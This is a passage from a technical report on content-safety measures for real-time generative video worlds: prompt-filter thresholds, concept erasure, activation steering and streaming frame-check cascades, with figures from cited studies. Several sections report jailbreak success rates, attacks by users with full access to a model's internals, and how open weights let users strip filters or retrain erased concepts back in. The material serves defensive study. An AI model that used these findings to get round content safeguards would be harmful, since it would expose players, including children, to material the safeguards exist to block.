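Refusing all risky subjects would remove those scenes, but it would also block many harmless ones. In the experiment, 31 of the 130 requests led to harm and 99 did not, so a complete ban would turn away about three harmless worlds for each harmful one. That might be acceptable for seven-year-olds, who don't need boxing matches in their games, but adults would have good reason to complain.

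Many filters produce a score and leave the operator to choose the threshold for refusal. The choice depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that a request leads to a violation, $C_h$ the cost of showing the violation and $C_r$ the cost of refusing a harmless request. Refusal is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_h}$$

If the operator considers a violation 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, it should refuse requests whose chance of a violation is above 1/20, or 5%. If it then adds a frame checker that prevents 90% of the damage, accepting a bad request becomes 1.9 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and the threshold rises to about 34%. Cao and colleagues' risky subjects, at about 24%, fall between these two thresholds, so the same operator should refuse a boxing match if it has no frame checker and allow it if it has a good one.

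A filter's raw score usually isn't the probability that a request will lead to a violation. To estimate that probability, the operator can score a large set of requests, run them all without blocking any, group them by score and calculate the share in each group that leads to a violation. The operator needs to repeat this after changing the model, since a new model may draw more or less blood for the same text.

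The filter needs different thresholds for different types of content. For mild violence, the operator can accept doubtful requests and rely on later checks. For sexual content involving children, the operator should refuse at the slightest suspicion, even though this will sometimes block an innocent request. Each age setting also needs its own threshold, because the violation that the filter predicts is different for age 7 than for age 16.

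The operator should also set a limit on wrong refusals, such as 1% of harmless requests, and test the screening against that limit with requests it didn't use to choose the threshold. About 300 harmless requests with no refusals would support that limit with 95% confidence. The test requests should resemble what the game's players actually type. The operator should test harmless requests about risky subjects separately, so that a low refusal rate on everyday requests doesn't hide a high one on those subjects.

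The message a player sees after a refusal also affects the figures. According to Google's help page, a world may fail to generate because the request broke its policy, too many people were using the service or the location isn't supported. A player who doesn't know which reason applies may try again, and a system that counts retries could mistake this for trying to get around the filter. A message such as "this game doesn't show injuries" helps honest players change their request. It also gives persistent rule-breakers some information, so it works best with a limit on retries.

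Google asks players who get blocked unexpectedly to send feedback, but most will just type something else. An operator can measure wrong refusals by having people review a random sample of refused requests each week.

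## Changing what the model is able to draw

Prompt filters can do little when a player innocently asks for a boxing match and the model draws blood. The operator can change the generator so that it is less likely to draw blood for anyone. If the change works, the generator never produces the harmful frames, so they can't enter the cached state and the game doesn't have to stop.

A developer can change what the model is able to draw before training, by leaving material out of the training data, or afterwards, by editing the weights. An operator can also adjust the sampling or the model's internal calculations while it generates, without changing the weights.

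### Filtering the training data

A developer can run a classifier over its training videos, discard those that show unwanted content such as gore, and train the model on the rest. The model then has little or no gore to imitate. Filtering adds no computation during play, and it doesn't rely on a separate safeguard that someone could switch off.

It has to happen before an expensive training run, though, so most studios can't do it. Matrix-Game, for example, was built on Wan2.2 and started with whatever that model had learned.

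Even perfect filtering of the training data might not be enough, because video models combine things they have learned separately. A model that has seen tunics and red paint can probably draw a red stain on a tunic. Similarly, a model that has learned about adult nudity and about children might combine them into sexual images of children, even if its training data contained nothing illegal. The safest course for a game is to remove all sexually explicit material from the training data, and Steam wouldn't accept such material from a live generator anyway. It is hard to say how much filtering helps in practice, since recent research on unsafe video has concentrated on models that are already trained.

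### Guiding the sampler away from a concept

Diffusion models usually exaggerate the effect of the player's text through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step, the model makes two predictions from the same noisy latent, and the sampler combines them. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PP-CFG*, write the combination as

$$v = v_\theta(x_t, t, c^-) + g\,\big(v_\theta(x_t, t, c^+) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c^-)\big)$$

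where $x_t$ is the noisy latent, $t$ is the stage of denoising, and $v_\theta$ is the model's prediction of how the latent should change. The text $c^+$ describes what the picture should contain. The text $c^-$ is either empty or names something unwanted, in which case it is called a negative prompt. The guidance scale $g$ sets how strongly the sampler follows the difference between the two predictions.

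At $g = 5$, the formula gives five times the wanted prediction minus four times the unwanted one, so the sampler moves toward the castle and away from the blood. At $g = 1$, the unwanted prediction cancels out and the negative prompt has no effect.

An operator can write a negative prompt in a minute and change it at any time, but negative prompts work poorly on the content that matters most. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them against nudity on a set of sexual requests. The share of videos with at least one nude frame rose from 20.3% to 22.7% on the generator CogVideoX-2B and fell from 26.8% to 24.6% on HunyuanVideo. Negative prompts worked better on ordinary objects, where the detection rate fell from 83.8% to 36.6%, but they also made the model worse at drawing unrelated objects, whose detection rate fell from 73.7% to 52.5%.

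Guidance is also awkward for live worlds because it requires two predictions, which roughly doubles the computation. Fast generators usually avoid this through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce in a few steps what a slower "teacher" does in dozens. Distillation typically builds a fixed amount of guidance into the student's weights, so the operator can no longer use a negative prompt (He et al.). Adding ordinary guidance back makes the output of few-step image models unusable, according to *VSF* (2025).

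He and colleagues avoid this with a model that processes the two texts separately, subtracts the effect of the negative one inside the network, and needs only one main pass per step. A four-step version of the video generator Wan2.1 scored 81.46 on VBench, a set of automatic quality tests, compared with 80.13 for its 50-step teacher. It also removed unwanted elements more often than the teacher. In that test the player's prompt named the element, so the result doesn't show whether a negative prompt would stop blood that nobody asked for.

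### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure trains the model to behave as if someone were always guiding it away from a concept. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, give the error that many such methods minimise:

$$L = \left\| v_\theta(z,c,t) - \big[v_{\theta^*}(z,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,(v_{\theta^*}(z,c,t) - v_{\theta^*}(z,\varnothing,t))\big] \right\|^2$$

Here $z$ is a noisy latent, $c$ is the concept to erase, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, $\theta^*$ is a frozen copy of the original model and $\theta$ is the model in training. The bracketed term is the guidance formula with a scale of $-\eta$, so it is what the original model would predict if the sampler steered it away from the concept. As the error shrinks, the edited model makes that prediction without guidance.

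Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, developed this idea for video and removed 16 concepts from the small version of Wan2.1: ten kinds of object, the styles of five painters, and nudity. They first change how text influences the picture, using a direct calculation that takes about a minute, but this alone leaves the concepts largely visible. They then train an adapter (a small set of added weights) for each concept, which takes about four hours. A router compares each prompt with the erased concepts and activates the adapters that match.

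The strongest of the eight earlier methods they tested was VideoEraser, which alters the prompt's encoding and the denoising but leaves the weights alone:

| Measure | Unedited | VideoEraser | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased objects recognised, averaged over frames | 77.8% | 15.5% | 4.9% |
| Frames flagged for nudity | 84% | 42% | 19% |
| Success of four sets of jailbreaks for nudity | 52–93% | 12–42% | 7–32% |

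The first row covers nine objects because the unedited model drew the tenth, a fish, as a duck. Quality on harmless prompts hardly changed, with the average VBench score falling from 84.97 to 84.22. Li and colleagues also erased violence and hate, and a classifier then flagged 16–17% of frames.

If an edit reduced harm in innocent scenes as much as FADE reduced nudity, the game with 10,000 opening requests a day would get about 48 harmful scenes from harmless requests on risky subjects, down from 214. This estimate is optimistic because FADE's router uses only the prompt. A request for a boxing match may not resemble "blood" closely enough to activate the adapter, and there is no prompt to check when a player walks onto a battlefield.

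Averages can also hide an erased concept that returns for a few frames mid-clip. FADE reduces this by varying each adapter's strength from frame to frame and training on the worst frames. Without that feature, the worst frame in a clip scored on average 8.5 percentage points above the clip's mean. The feature cut that gap to 2.7 points, although the mean itself rose slightly. An operator should judge an edit by its worst frames, because in the example age specification a single frame above the permitted level starts an incident.

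CleanVideo leaves the original weights frozen and inserts small modules between the layers. They push the model's internal state toward a safe substitute, such as a clothed person in place of a naked one. A gate controls how hard they push:

$$\text{gate} = \sigma(z_{\text{picture}}) \times \sigma(z_{\text{stage}}) \times \sigma(z_{\text{text}})$$

Each of the three $\sigma$ terms is a score between 0 and 1. The first depends mainly on the developing picture, the second on the stage of denoising, and the third on the prompt. The gate multiplies the scores, so one low score is enough to keep the module from acting, which protects harmless scenes.

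On the sexual requests that negative prompts had failed to handle, CleanVideo cut the share of videos with any nude frame from 20.3% to 1.7% on CogVideoX-2B and from 26.8% to 7.5% on HunyuanVideo. On prompts designed to get past safeguards, HunyuanVideo's rate fell from 61.6% to 7.9%. These rates aren't comparable with FADE's, because the two teams used different prompts and measures. Generation took about 9% longer with CleanVideo. In harmless videos from CogVideoX-2B, motion barely changed, but the image quality score fell from 0.612 to 0.578.

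Liao and colleagues limit the method to things that have a clear visual form and an obvious substitute. They report favourable results for visible blood and narrowly defined gore but don't claim to cover violence in general. CleanVideo might therefore keep blood off a guard's tunic, but it wouldn't stop a player from hitting the guard after he surrenders.

Removing the action itself is a separate research problem. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) treats actions such as stabbing and shooting differently from objects and styles. But even a perfect method for erasing sword blows would remove too much for the 12 setting, which allows a blow against an armed bandit but forbids the same blow against a kneeling bandit. If the game has an engine, the engine should enforce that rule.

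### Steering the hidden states

FADE and CleanVideo need a list of concepts to remove. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, look for a single internal difference between safe and unsafe videos and use it to steer the generator. Their method, REINS, doesn't train the generator. It works with the hidden states, the arrays of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next:

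1. The generator makes videos from 500 prompts that are likely to produce unsafe content, and the system records the hidden states during the first half of denoising.
2. A classifier labels each finished video safe or unsafe.
3. For each layer, the system averages each video's hidden states and finds the direction that depends most strongly on the labels.
4. The team tries the directions on new videos and picks the layer that improves safety most without too much loss of quality. This is usually a layer about halfway through the network.

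Step 3 uses a method called supervised principal component analysis. With only two labels, it reduces to the difference between two averages:

$$\delta = \frac{\bar r_{\text{safe}} - \bar r_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert \bar r_{\text{safe}} - \bar r_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert}$$

where $\bar r_{\text{safe}}$ is the average hidden state of the safe videos and $\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}$ that of the unsafe ones. (In their experiments, the team computed a direction for each denoising step and blended six components into it.) During generation, the system replaces each hidden state $h$ at the chosen layer with

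$$h' = h + \lambda\delta$$

and rescales the result so that colours don't drift. The strength $\lambda$ depends on the model and ranged from 5 to 410. REINS does this only in the first half of denoising, when the model settles the content and broad motion of the scene.

The team tested six models that generate video from text: CogVideoX-2B and 5B, Wan2.1, Mochi-1, Allegro and LTX-Video. It also tested versions of CogVideoX, LTX-Video and Wan that start from a picture. The prompts came from two safety benchmarks, SafeSora and SafeWatch-Bench. An automatic judge compared the quality of steered and unsteered videos, so 50% in the last two columns means no difference:

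| Models | Benchmark | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Steered video looks better | Steered video moves better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six from text | SafeSora | 47% | 25% | 51% | 58% |
| Three from a picture | SafeSora | 53% | 29% | 15% | 32% |
| Six from text | SafeWatch-Bench | 66% | 49% | 53% | 64% |
| Three from a picture | SafeWatch-Bench | 94% | 65% | 37% | 57% |

With REINS, the share of unsafe videos across all nine models fell from 49% to 26% on SafeSora and from 75% to 54% on SafeWatch-Bench. The effect varied widely between models. LTX-Video dropped from 25% to 1% on SafeSora, while the Wan model that starts from a picture still produced unsafe videos for 82% of the SafeWatch-Bench prompts. REINS can therefore only supplement other safeguards.

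Kundu and colleagues' conclusion that REINS preserves quality is fair for the models that start from text. But for the models that start from a picture, the judge preferred the steered version's appearance in only 15% of SafeSora comparisons. Project Genie also starts each world from a picture, so an operator should expect steering to reduce visual quality until a test shows otherwise.

The team also compared REINS with a prompt filter on Wan2.1. On standard prompts, the share of safe results was 52% without a defence, 67% with the filter and 72% with REINS. On prompts written to defeat safeguards, the figures were 42%, 61% and 79%. The filter raised the share of safe results by 19 points on these prompts and by 15 points on standard ones, although the paper describes it as collapsing under attack. REINS did better in both tests, and an operator can use the two together.

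An operator would also have to choose its own labels, because the direction depends on what the classifier labels unsafe. A classifier for a game rated 12, for example, should accept a bloodless sword fight. Finding a new direction takes little compute, since the whole process took less than 24 hours on one graphics processor for a small model. It is unknown whether a single direction can separate bloodless fighting from bloody fighting. The operator would need to check picture quality at the same time, because steering the late layers made every video count as safe only by destroying the picture.

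### From finished clips to live worlds

FADE, CleanVideo and REINS were developed on generators that differ from a live world in speed and length:

| Method | Frames per test clip | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| FADE | 81 | 50 |
| CleanVideo | 17 | 50 |
| REINS | 17–57 | 25–50 |

*Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) describes a distilled world model that ran at 60 frames a second for over an hour, or more than 216,000 frames. But *EraseAnything++* (2026) warns that existing erasure methods often fail to keep a concept out of longer videos, and Li and colleagues leave longer clips and generators that work chunk by chunk to future research.

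The best evidence on fast generators comes from still images. Ziv and Sharif found that few-step models were often less safe than their teachers, and that using fewer steps consistently produced more unsafe images. Erasure also worked less well on the few-step models, even when the researchers erased the concept from the teacher before distillation. They suggest this is because a small change to a few-step model's weights can drastically alter its next prediction, and because the guidance built into those weights distorts the direction that erasure relies on.

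DICE is an erasure method designed for distilled models. It keeps the edited model close to the distilled original and trains on noisy versions of images that the distilled model made. On the image generator FLUX Schnell, it cut the share of unsafe images to 4.6%, while earlier methods left at least 16.1%. Erasure can therefore work on fast models, but an operator can't assume that an edit designed for a 50-step model will work on a four-step one. REINS might have a similar problem, since the first half of four steps is only two steps.

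When a player changes the text, the model's cached state still carries the meaning of the old text, so the model may follow the new text late or ignore it, according to *LongLive* (2025). *LongLive* fixes this by rebuilding the cache with the new text, but according to *Infinity-RoPE* (2025), rebuilding leaves some of the old content behind and adds a delay. *DeCoPrune* (2026) helps explain the cache's influence. Where the cache already determines part of the picture, denoising mostly recovers what is there.

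This suggests that an edited model could keep drawing blood already in its cache, even if it no longer introduced new blood. None of these studies tested that directly. If so, changing the model would be better at preventing violations than at ending them, and the operator would still have to deal with the cache after a violation.

Methods that depend on text may also have little effect in a world that responds mainly to movement. In the experiment on walking through walls, Dai and colleagues found that a text instruction could steer the one generator controlled by keystrokes but not the five controlled by camera positions. The network they added reduced violations by changing the player's movement, not what the model could draw.

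An operator should measure an edit's effect on its own generator, using the same starting scenes and player inputs before and after the edit. Half of the tests could start from a clean cache and half from a cache that already contains the unwanted content. The difference between the two halves would show how much the cache undoes the edit.

### One model for several age bands

Once a developer has removed a concept from the weights, every player loses it. A game rated 18 may show gore that a game rated 7 may not, so one permanently edited model can't serve both. The operator could keep a separate model for each band, but it would have to store, test and update all of them. The alternative is a restriction that the system can switch for each session:

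| Method | Can it differ between players? |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Only with a separate model |
| Permanent change to the weights | Only with a separate model |
| FADE's adapters | Yes, by choosing which ones are active |
| REINS | Yes, by changing the strength or the direction |
| Negative prompt | Yes, if the distilled model still accepts one |

FADE's adapters suit this purpose because each covers one concept and is only 1.15 megabytes. A game could use the adapters for blood and gore at the 7 and 12 age settings, only the gore adapter at 16, and neither at 18. FADE's initial edit covers all the erased concepts together, so the operator would also need to prepare a version of it for each age setting. Li and colleagues didn't test their adapters as age settings, and each combination would need its own tests.

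A permanent change to the model is better than a switch for content that the operator bans at every age. Restrictions on all other content should be on by default. If an adapter fails to load, the session shouldn't start, because the player would otherwise get the adult model even though nobody chose it.

### When the weights are public

Anyone can download the weights of Matrix-Game and Hunyuan-GameCraft, two real-time world models that *AlayaWorld* contrasts with the closed Genie 3. A publisher can release weights under a licence that forbids illegal or abusive use. The licence gives the publisher grounds to sue, and an established studio will probably respect it. But the model runs just as well for someone who ignores the licence, and the publisher can't see what people generate on their own computers.

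Most open video models have no built-in safeguards, according to Kundu and colleagues. Any prompt filter or frame checker the publisher supplies is separate software, and users can run the model without it. The same is true of CleanVideo's modules, FADE's adapters and REINS. Liao and colleagues say their method does not protect against an attacker who can remove it.

Publishers of open models therefore have the strongest reason to change the weights. If they release only the edited version, a user can't restore the erased concept by deleting a file, though a determined user can still restore it by training the model further. Kundu and colleagues cite earlier research in which light retraining brought back concepts erased from image models. Filtering the training data may last longer, since there is no hidden concept to recover, but a user could still teach the model the concept from new examples.

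Some attacks work even when the safeguard stays in place. Liao and colleagues tested CleanVideo against simulated attackers who had full access to the protected model's internals, using 100 prompts that strongly invited nudity. Two kinds of attack produced unsafe videos for 22% and 28% of the prompts, compared with 47% and 61% on the unprotected model. This reduction of roughly half is much less protection than CleanVideo gave against ordinary requests.

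Age bands need restrictions that an operator can switch off for adults, but when a model's weights are open, any user with the files can switch those restrictions off too. A studio can use switchable restrictions safely if it runs the model on its own servers, because players never receive the files. If the model ships to run on players' own graphics cards, the studio should make its most important restrictions permanent.

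The choice may also have legal consequences. For a general-purpose model, the EU's ban on abusive sexual imagery depends partly on whether users can get the material without significant technical changes. Retraining a model is arguably a significant change, while deleting a filter may not be. No court has ruled on either question.

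## Checking frames as they are produced

Prompt filters and changes to the model do not prevent every harmful scene. To catch the rest, an operator has to inspect the generated frames, and in a live world it has only a moment to do so. Some published advice assumes a finished video. *SANA-Streaming* (2026) presents a system that edits video in real time, but it suggests checking the output by running a classifier on frames from the beginning, middle and end of each video before release. An operator cannot do this while a game session is running, because the final frames do not exist yet.

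### Release, inspect or stop

Cao and colleagues treat moderating a stream as a series of decisions. Whenever the generator finishes a chunk, the safeguard can release it, inspect it more closely or stop the stream. They judge a safeguard by its exposure, which grows by up to 12 frames with each harmful chunk it releases.

The most accurate checker in the study, called the verifier, is a video language model that processes all the frames of a chunk together to detect whether they show harm. It takes about a third of a second per chunk, and in an ordinary session nearly all of that time would go to harmless chunks. The team therefore asked which chunks were worth sending to the verifier.

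### A cheap score before an expensive check

Their answer is a cascade, in which a small network called the scorer picks the chunks that the verifier reads:

1. The generator denoises a new chunk. During the last denoising pass, the scorer reads the hidden state at layer 10 of the generator's 30 layers. The generator computes these numbers anyway, so reading them costs almost nothing.
2. The scorer turns them into a single number $s_t$, which is higher for more suspicious chunks.
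3. If $s_t$ is below a threshold $q$, the system decodes the chunk and releases it.
4. If $s_t$ reaches $q$, the system decodes the chunk but holds it back while the verifier reads the frames.
5. If the verifier finds harm, the stream stops. Otherwise the system releases the chunk and continues.

In symbols, the system stops at the first chunk for which $a_t = 1$, where

$$a_t = \mathbb{1}[s_t \ge q] \cdot V(f_t)$$

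The first factor is 1 if the score reaches the threshold, and the second is 1 if the verifier classifies the decoded frames $f_t$ as harmful. Each is 0 otherwise. Harmful frames can get through because the scorer doesn't flag the chunk or because the verifier wrongly clears it. An operator should count these failures separately, since improving the verifier doesn't help with chunks it never receives.

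To set the threshold, the operator records the highest score that each of $n$ harmless streams reaches, sorts these values from lowest to highest, and picks the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 112 streams and $\alpha$ = 5%, that is the 108th value, which leaves four streams above it. This method, called conformal calibration, guarantees that a new harmless stream of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold.

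That guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of calibration streams the operator might have drawn, so one unlucky set can miss the target. With a target of 1%, Cao and colleagues found that 3.5% of new harmless streams crossed the threshold. The guarantee also limits only unnecessary inspections, not exposure. And it requires new streams to be of the same kind as the calibration streams, which is demanding for a game, because a threshold calibrated on meadows may not hold on a battlefield. For their main results, the team instead chose the threshold so that the verifier would read about five frames of each harmless stream. They set it on half of the streams and measured the results on the other half, then swapped the halves.

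The scorer's threshold can be low because a false alarm triggers only one verifier call, and the viewer keeps watching. When the team let the scorer stop streams by itself, it interrupted 4.4% of harmless streams and still let through 6.61 harmful frames on average, nearly three times as many as the cascade.

One might expect it to help if the scorer added up its suspicions over several chunks. The team tried a running total,

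$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + s_t)$$

which grows while scores are high and falls back towards zero when they are low. In the cascade it made no real difference (2.43 frames, compared with 2.35 for single scores). Harmful scenes in the test tended to persist once they began, so the first harmful chunk usually crossed a low threshold without help. The total was useful when the scorer had to stop streams alone and could interrupt no more than 1% of harmless ones. There it cut exposure from 18.82 frames to 11.61, which makes it worth considering for an operator that can't afford a verifier.

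### How much harm reached the viewer

The main experiment used 599 streams from Self-Forcing, each about five seconds long (81 frames at 16 frames a second). Of these, 374 came from requests for pornography, gore, disturbing imagery or dangerous actions, and 225 from requests for everyday scenes. A prompt filter would have blocked nearly all the harmful requests, so the team ran them without one to test the frame checks alone.

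| Safeguard | Harmful frames seen | In seconds | Frames inspected per harmless stream | Harmless streams interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 2.89 | 0 | 0% |
| Image checker on every frame | 9.36 | 0.59 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Verifier on every chunk | 0.91 | 0.06 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Cascade | 2.35 | 0.15 | 5.3 | 0.4% |
| Verifier on random chunks | 37.20 | 2.33 | 4.8 | 0.9% |

The cascade let through about 1.4 more harmful frames than running the verifier on every chunk, but it did only a fifteenth as much inspection on harmless streams. The same verifier achieved little when it did a similar amount of inspection on randomly chosen chunks, so nearly all of the benefit comes from choosing the right chunks. A fixed schedule of inspecting only the opening chunk also did poorly. It required more inspection than the cascade and let through 13.40 harmful frames on average, and 32.34 when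 the request was for violence that began partway through.

Lateness explains only a small part of the image checker's result. The figure of 9.36 is for a checker that sees frames after their release. When the team held frames back until the checker had finished, exposure fell to 7.27, so most of the harm got through because the checker didn't recognise it. The image checker was also slower, taking 2.46 seconds per chunk compared with 0.32 for the video language model.

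Average exposure doesn't show how often harmful frames reach viewers. With the cascade, viewers saw at least one harmful frame in 19% of the streams from harmful requests, compared with about 10% when the verifier checked every chunk. In the streams where the cascade failed, it let through about 12 frames on average, or three quarters of a second. That is within the 24-frame limit of the example 12 setting, but each case would still count as an incident. An operator who wants fewer incidents can have the verifier read more frames. When it read 10.2 frames of each harmless stream, exposure fell to 1.49 frames, and at 40.3 it fell to 0.91, the same as inspecting everything.

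The figure of 2.35 is probably a little low. When the team retrained the scorer from three random starting points, exposure ranged from 3.17 to 4.36 frames, so an operator building this system can expect about three or four.

The experiment is also partly circular, because the video language model that serves as the verifier helped to label the harmful frames. The team therefore relabelled the streams with an unrelated safety model. At that model's usual threshold, the cascade left 0.66 harmful frames and random inspection left 21.92. At a more sensitive threshold, the cascade left 9.85 and random inspection left 52.70. The cascade's advantage also held in an audit by human participants, but the number of harmful frames it leaves depends heavily on who or what decides that a frame is harmful.

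### The cost during play

Cao and colleagues conclude that their safeguards add little to the viewer's wait, which is true in their setup, where a chunk takes 1.87 seconds to generate. A game that runs in real time has less time for checks. Matrix-Game 4.0, for example, has about 19 milliseconds to spare for every four frames. The scorer takes 1.8 milliseconds per chunk, so it would fit in almost any such game, but the verifier takes 322 milliseconds and would be too slow to run on the same card as the game.

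A chunk plays for 750 milliseconds, so a verifier on a separate card can check one chunk while the generator works on the next. The player still has to wait for the result. In harmless streams, the cascade called the verifier on about one chunk in 16, or once every 12 seconds of play, and without a buffer the picture would freeze for a third of a second each time. The operator could instead delay every chunk by a third of a second, which keeps the picture smooth but means the controls always respond later. People exploring a landscape might accept that delay, but players of a shooter would notice it at once.

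The cascade matters more for the operator's bill. A card that ran the verifier on every chunk could keep up with about two players. With the cascade, it could serve about 37 players in harmless scenes, with some allowance for moments when several of them need the verifier at once. The verifier also takes 15.8 gigabytes of memory, more than the generator's 13.8, while the scorer takes nine megabytes.

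### Longer streams, new text and other generators

The team also ran streams of 21 chunks, which last about 15.6 seconds. Viewers saw 134.01 harmful frames (8.4 seconds) without a safeguard, 2.09 with the verifier on every chunk and 8.78 with the cascade. The team had kept the cascade's budget at about five frames per harmless stream even though the streams were three times as long, so the verifier checked under 3% of harmless frames, compared with 6.5% in the short streams. Raising the budget to about 20 frames cut exposure to 3.76 frames, or 0.24 seconds. An operator should therefore set its budget per minute of play, because a fixed budget per session covers a smaller share of the frames in longer sessions.

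Changes of text were a more serious problem. When an unsafe request replaced the original one partway through, the cascade let through 6.63 of 10.93 harmful frames, and random inspection using the same amount of compute let through 9.66. Running the verifier on every chunk let through only 1.48, so the verifier could recognise most of the harm when it was run. The problem was the scorer, which reads the generator's hidden state. That state still reflected the harmless opening in the cache after the picture had begun to change. Pornography after a change of text was the worst case, with exposure falling only from 16.73 frames to 12.96.

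This weakness affects the feature that makes a world like Genie 4 interesting, which is that players can change it by typing. An operator could work around it by sending every chunk to the verifier for a while after each edit. Ten seconds of full inspection would take about 14 calls, which is manageable if players type once a minute but a heavy load if they type constantly. Nobody has tested how long the full inspection needs to last.

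The scorer also did less well on requests that don't mention any harm, such as the boxing match. The cascade reduced harmful frames on these requests from 7.91 without a safeguard to 3.26, while an image checker that sampled two frames a second reduced them to 2.08. This makes sense because the harm that a generator adds unprompted is mostly visible in a single frame. However, the image checker inspected twice as many frames and took longer on each. When the team retrained the scorer on requests of this type, exposure on new ones fell from 3.89 frames to between 2.64 and 2.81. In a game with a prompt filter, most of the remaining harm may be accidental, so the operator should train the scorer on examples of accidental harm from its own game and compare it with a simple image checker before relying on it.

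On LongLive, a separate streaming system, the verifier checked more frames than intended with the original scorer and threshold, and 2.40 harmful frames out of 50.99 remained, which seems as good as on Self-Forcing. When the team adjusted the threshold to restore the intended number of checks, 4.23 remained, or 3.57 with a retrained scorer. Random inspection left 41.71. The approach evidently works on more than one system, but both derive from the same video model and neither takes key presses. How it would perform on a generator with a different design is unknown.

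### False alarms over a whole session

A false alarm rate of 0.4% seems negligible until one remembers that it applies to five seconds of video. A ten-minute session contains 120 such stretches. If errors in them were independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one interruption would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{120} \approx 0.38$$

The same calculation for the verifier on every chunk, at 1.8%, gives 89%.

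The checker's errors within a session are unlikely to be independent. A player who spends ten minutes in a boxing gym gives the checker the same doubtful scene repeatedly, while a scene in a meadow may never score near the threshold. False alarms would then cluster in fewer sessions and keep annoying the same people. Pictures also tend to drift as a session gets longer, which could make the checker less reliable than it is on a fresh five-second clip.

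The rate is also very uncertain because it rests on a single interruption among 225 harmless streams. Cao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 2.47%, which would mean an interruption in anywhere from 9% to 95% of ten-minute sessions. With the larger budget, the cascade interrupted one of 236 harmless streams, each three times as long, which works out at about 15% of ten-minute sessions. This estimate is slightly more hopeful, but it also depends on one event. All the harmless streams showed everyday scenes, so a fantasy adventure with permitted sword fights might be interrupted more often.

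The example specification allows interruptions in 2% of harmless one-hour sessions. An operator would need about 150 hours of harmless play without a false alarm to support that limit with 95% confidence, again assuming independence.

### Harm that lies in the order of events

A checker that ignores the order of frames can't tell a harmful sequence from a harmless shuffle of it, but people can, as Cao, Guo and colleagues found in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026).

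The streaming experiment by Cao and colleagues supports using a verifier that reads motion. When they replaced the video language model in the cascade with the image checker, exposure rose from 2.35 to 8.26 frames on the same budget. Even with the video model, the cascade was less effective against dangerous actions than against harm visible in a single frame. It removed 77% of the harmful frames from the action streams (from 13.95 to 3.27) and 96% from the others (from 54.22 to 2.12), mainly because the scorer reacted later to actions. When the team raised the budget to 20 frames, exposure to dangerous actions fell to 0.82 frames, below the 1.11 for harm visible in a single frame.

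The team also tried to make the scorer sensitive to frame order by training it to score a harmful chunk higher than the same chunk with its frames shuffled. The scorer learned to do this, but exposure didn't reliably improve, and a version that couldn't detect frame order performed about as well. Chunks are probably too short for the order of their frames to matter much.

That short window also limits the verifier, since in this design it reads one chunk at a time. Three quarters of a second can show a blade striking someone, but not that the victim dropped his sword and knelt four seconds earlier, which in the example specification turns a permitted blow into level 4 violence. The checker in that specification has to consider at least ten seconds, or about 14 chunks.

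An operator could give the verifier all 14 chunks at each call, but that would slow it down considerably. The operator could also show it the newest chunk with one frame from each earlier one, or have a language model keep a running note such as "the bandit has surrendered" and add it to the verifier's instructions. If the game has an engine, the engine can supply that fact directly. The streaming experiment tested none of these arrangements, so it provides little evidence about rules that depend on events further back.

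### Inspecting an unfinished picture

The cascade's scorer waits until the last denoising pass. Two methods for still images look earlier, while the picture is only partly formed:

| Method | What the checker reads | When | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade's scorer | Hidden state | Last denoising pass | Streaming video |
| FlowGuard | Rough sketch of the picture | Step 20 of 50 in the main test | Stills from nine generators |
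| InGuard | Estimate of the finished latent | 44–50% of the way through | Stills from five generators |

Decoding is a large part of the cost of a frame check. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, avoid the full decoder by training a much simpler one for each generator,

$$\hat{x} = Wz + b$$

where $z$ is the half-denoised latent and $\hat{x}$ is a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Because this is only a multiplication and an addition, the decoder can learn $W$ and $b$ from as few as 100 examples. The system then blurs away fine noise and passes the sketch to a classifier. The team trained the classifier on nearly finished pictures first and gradually gave it noisier ones. According to the paper, the simple decoder cut the time to produce a picture from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and peak memory by over 97%.

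The classifier that worked from the sketches was useful but not accurate enough to make the final decision. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful images caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 out of 1. It missed about a third of the harmful images on two of the four generators it hadn't been trained on. The reported accuracy figures also imply that it flagged about 8% to 28% of harmless images, depending on the generator. Those images came from risky prompts, so ordinary scenes would probably cause fewer false alarms, but a game still couldn't stop for every alarm. It would make more sense to use FlowGuard's score to decide when to call a verifier.

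Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, skip the sketch and classify latents directly. They use a generator that moves from noise at $t = 0$ to a clean latent at $t = 1$, and that predicts a direction of change $v$ at each step. Following that direction to the end in one jump gives an estimate of the finished latent:

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

The generator has already computed $v$, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. Halfway through denoising, the classifier's average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points below that of a classifier that examined finished images. Stopping an image at that point saved 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps. The classifier covers pornography, gore and five cartoon characters.

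In a live world, early warning may matter more than saving computation. In Self-Forcing, flagging a chunk after two of the four denoising passes would give more than a second of warning before the decoder finished the frames. A system could use that time to prepare a replacement.

It's uncertain how well this would work on video. Cao and colleagues found that a simple classifier scored a randomly chosen harmful chunk above a randomly chosen harmless one 86% of the time when it used hidden states and 75% when it used the finished latents. InGuard's classifier is far larger and might do better with the same latents. Its developers leave video to future work, and FlowGuard's tests also covered only single images. Neither method would detect harm that depends on motion unless it processed several frames together.

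### Checking generated sound

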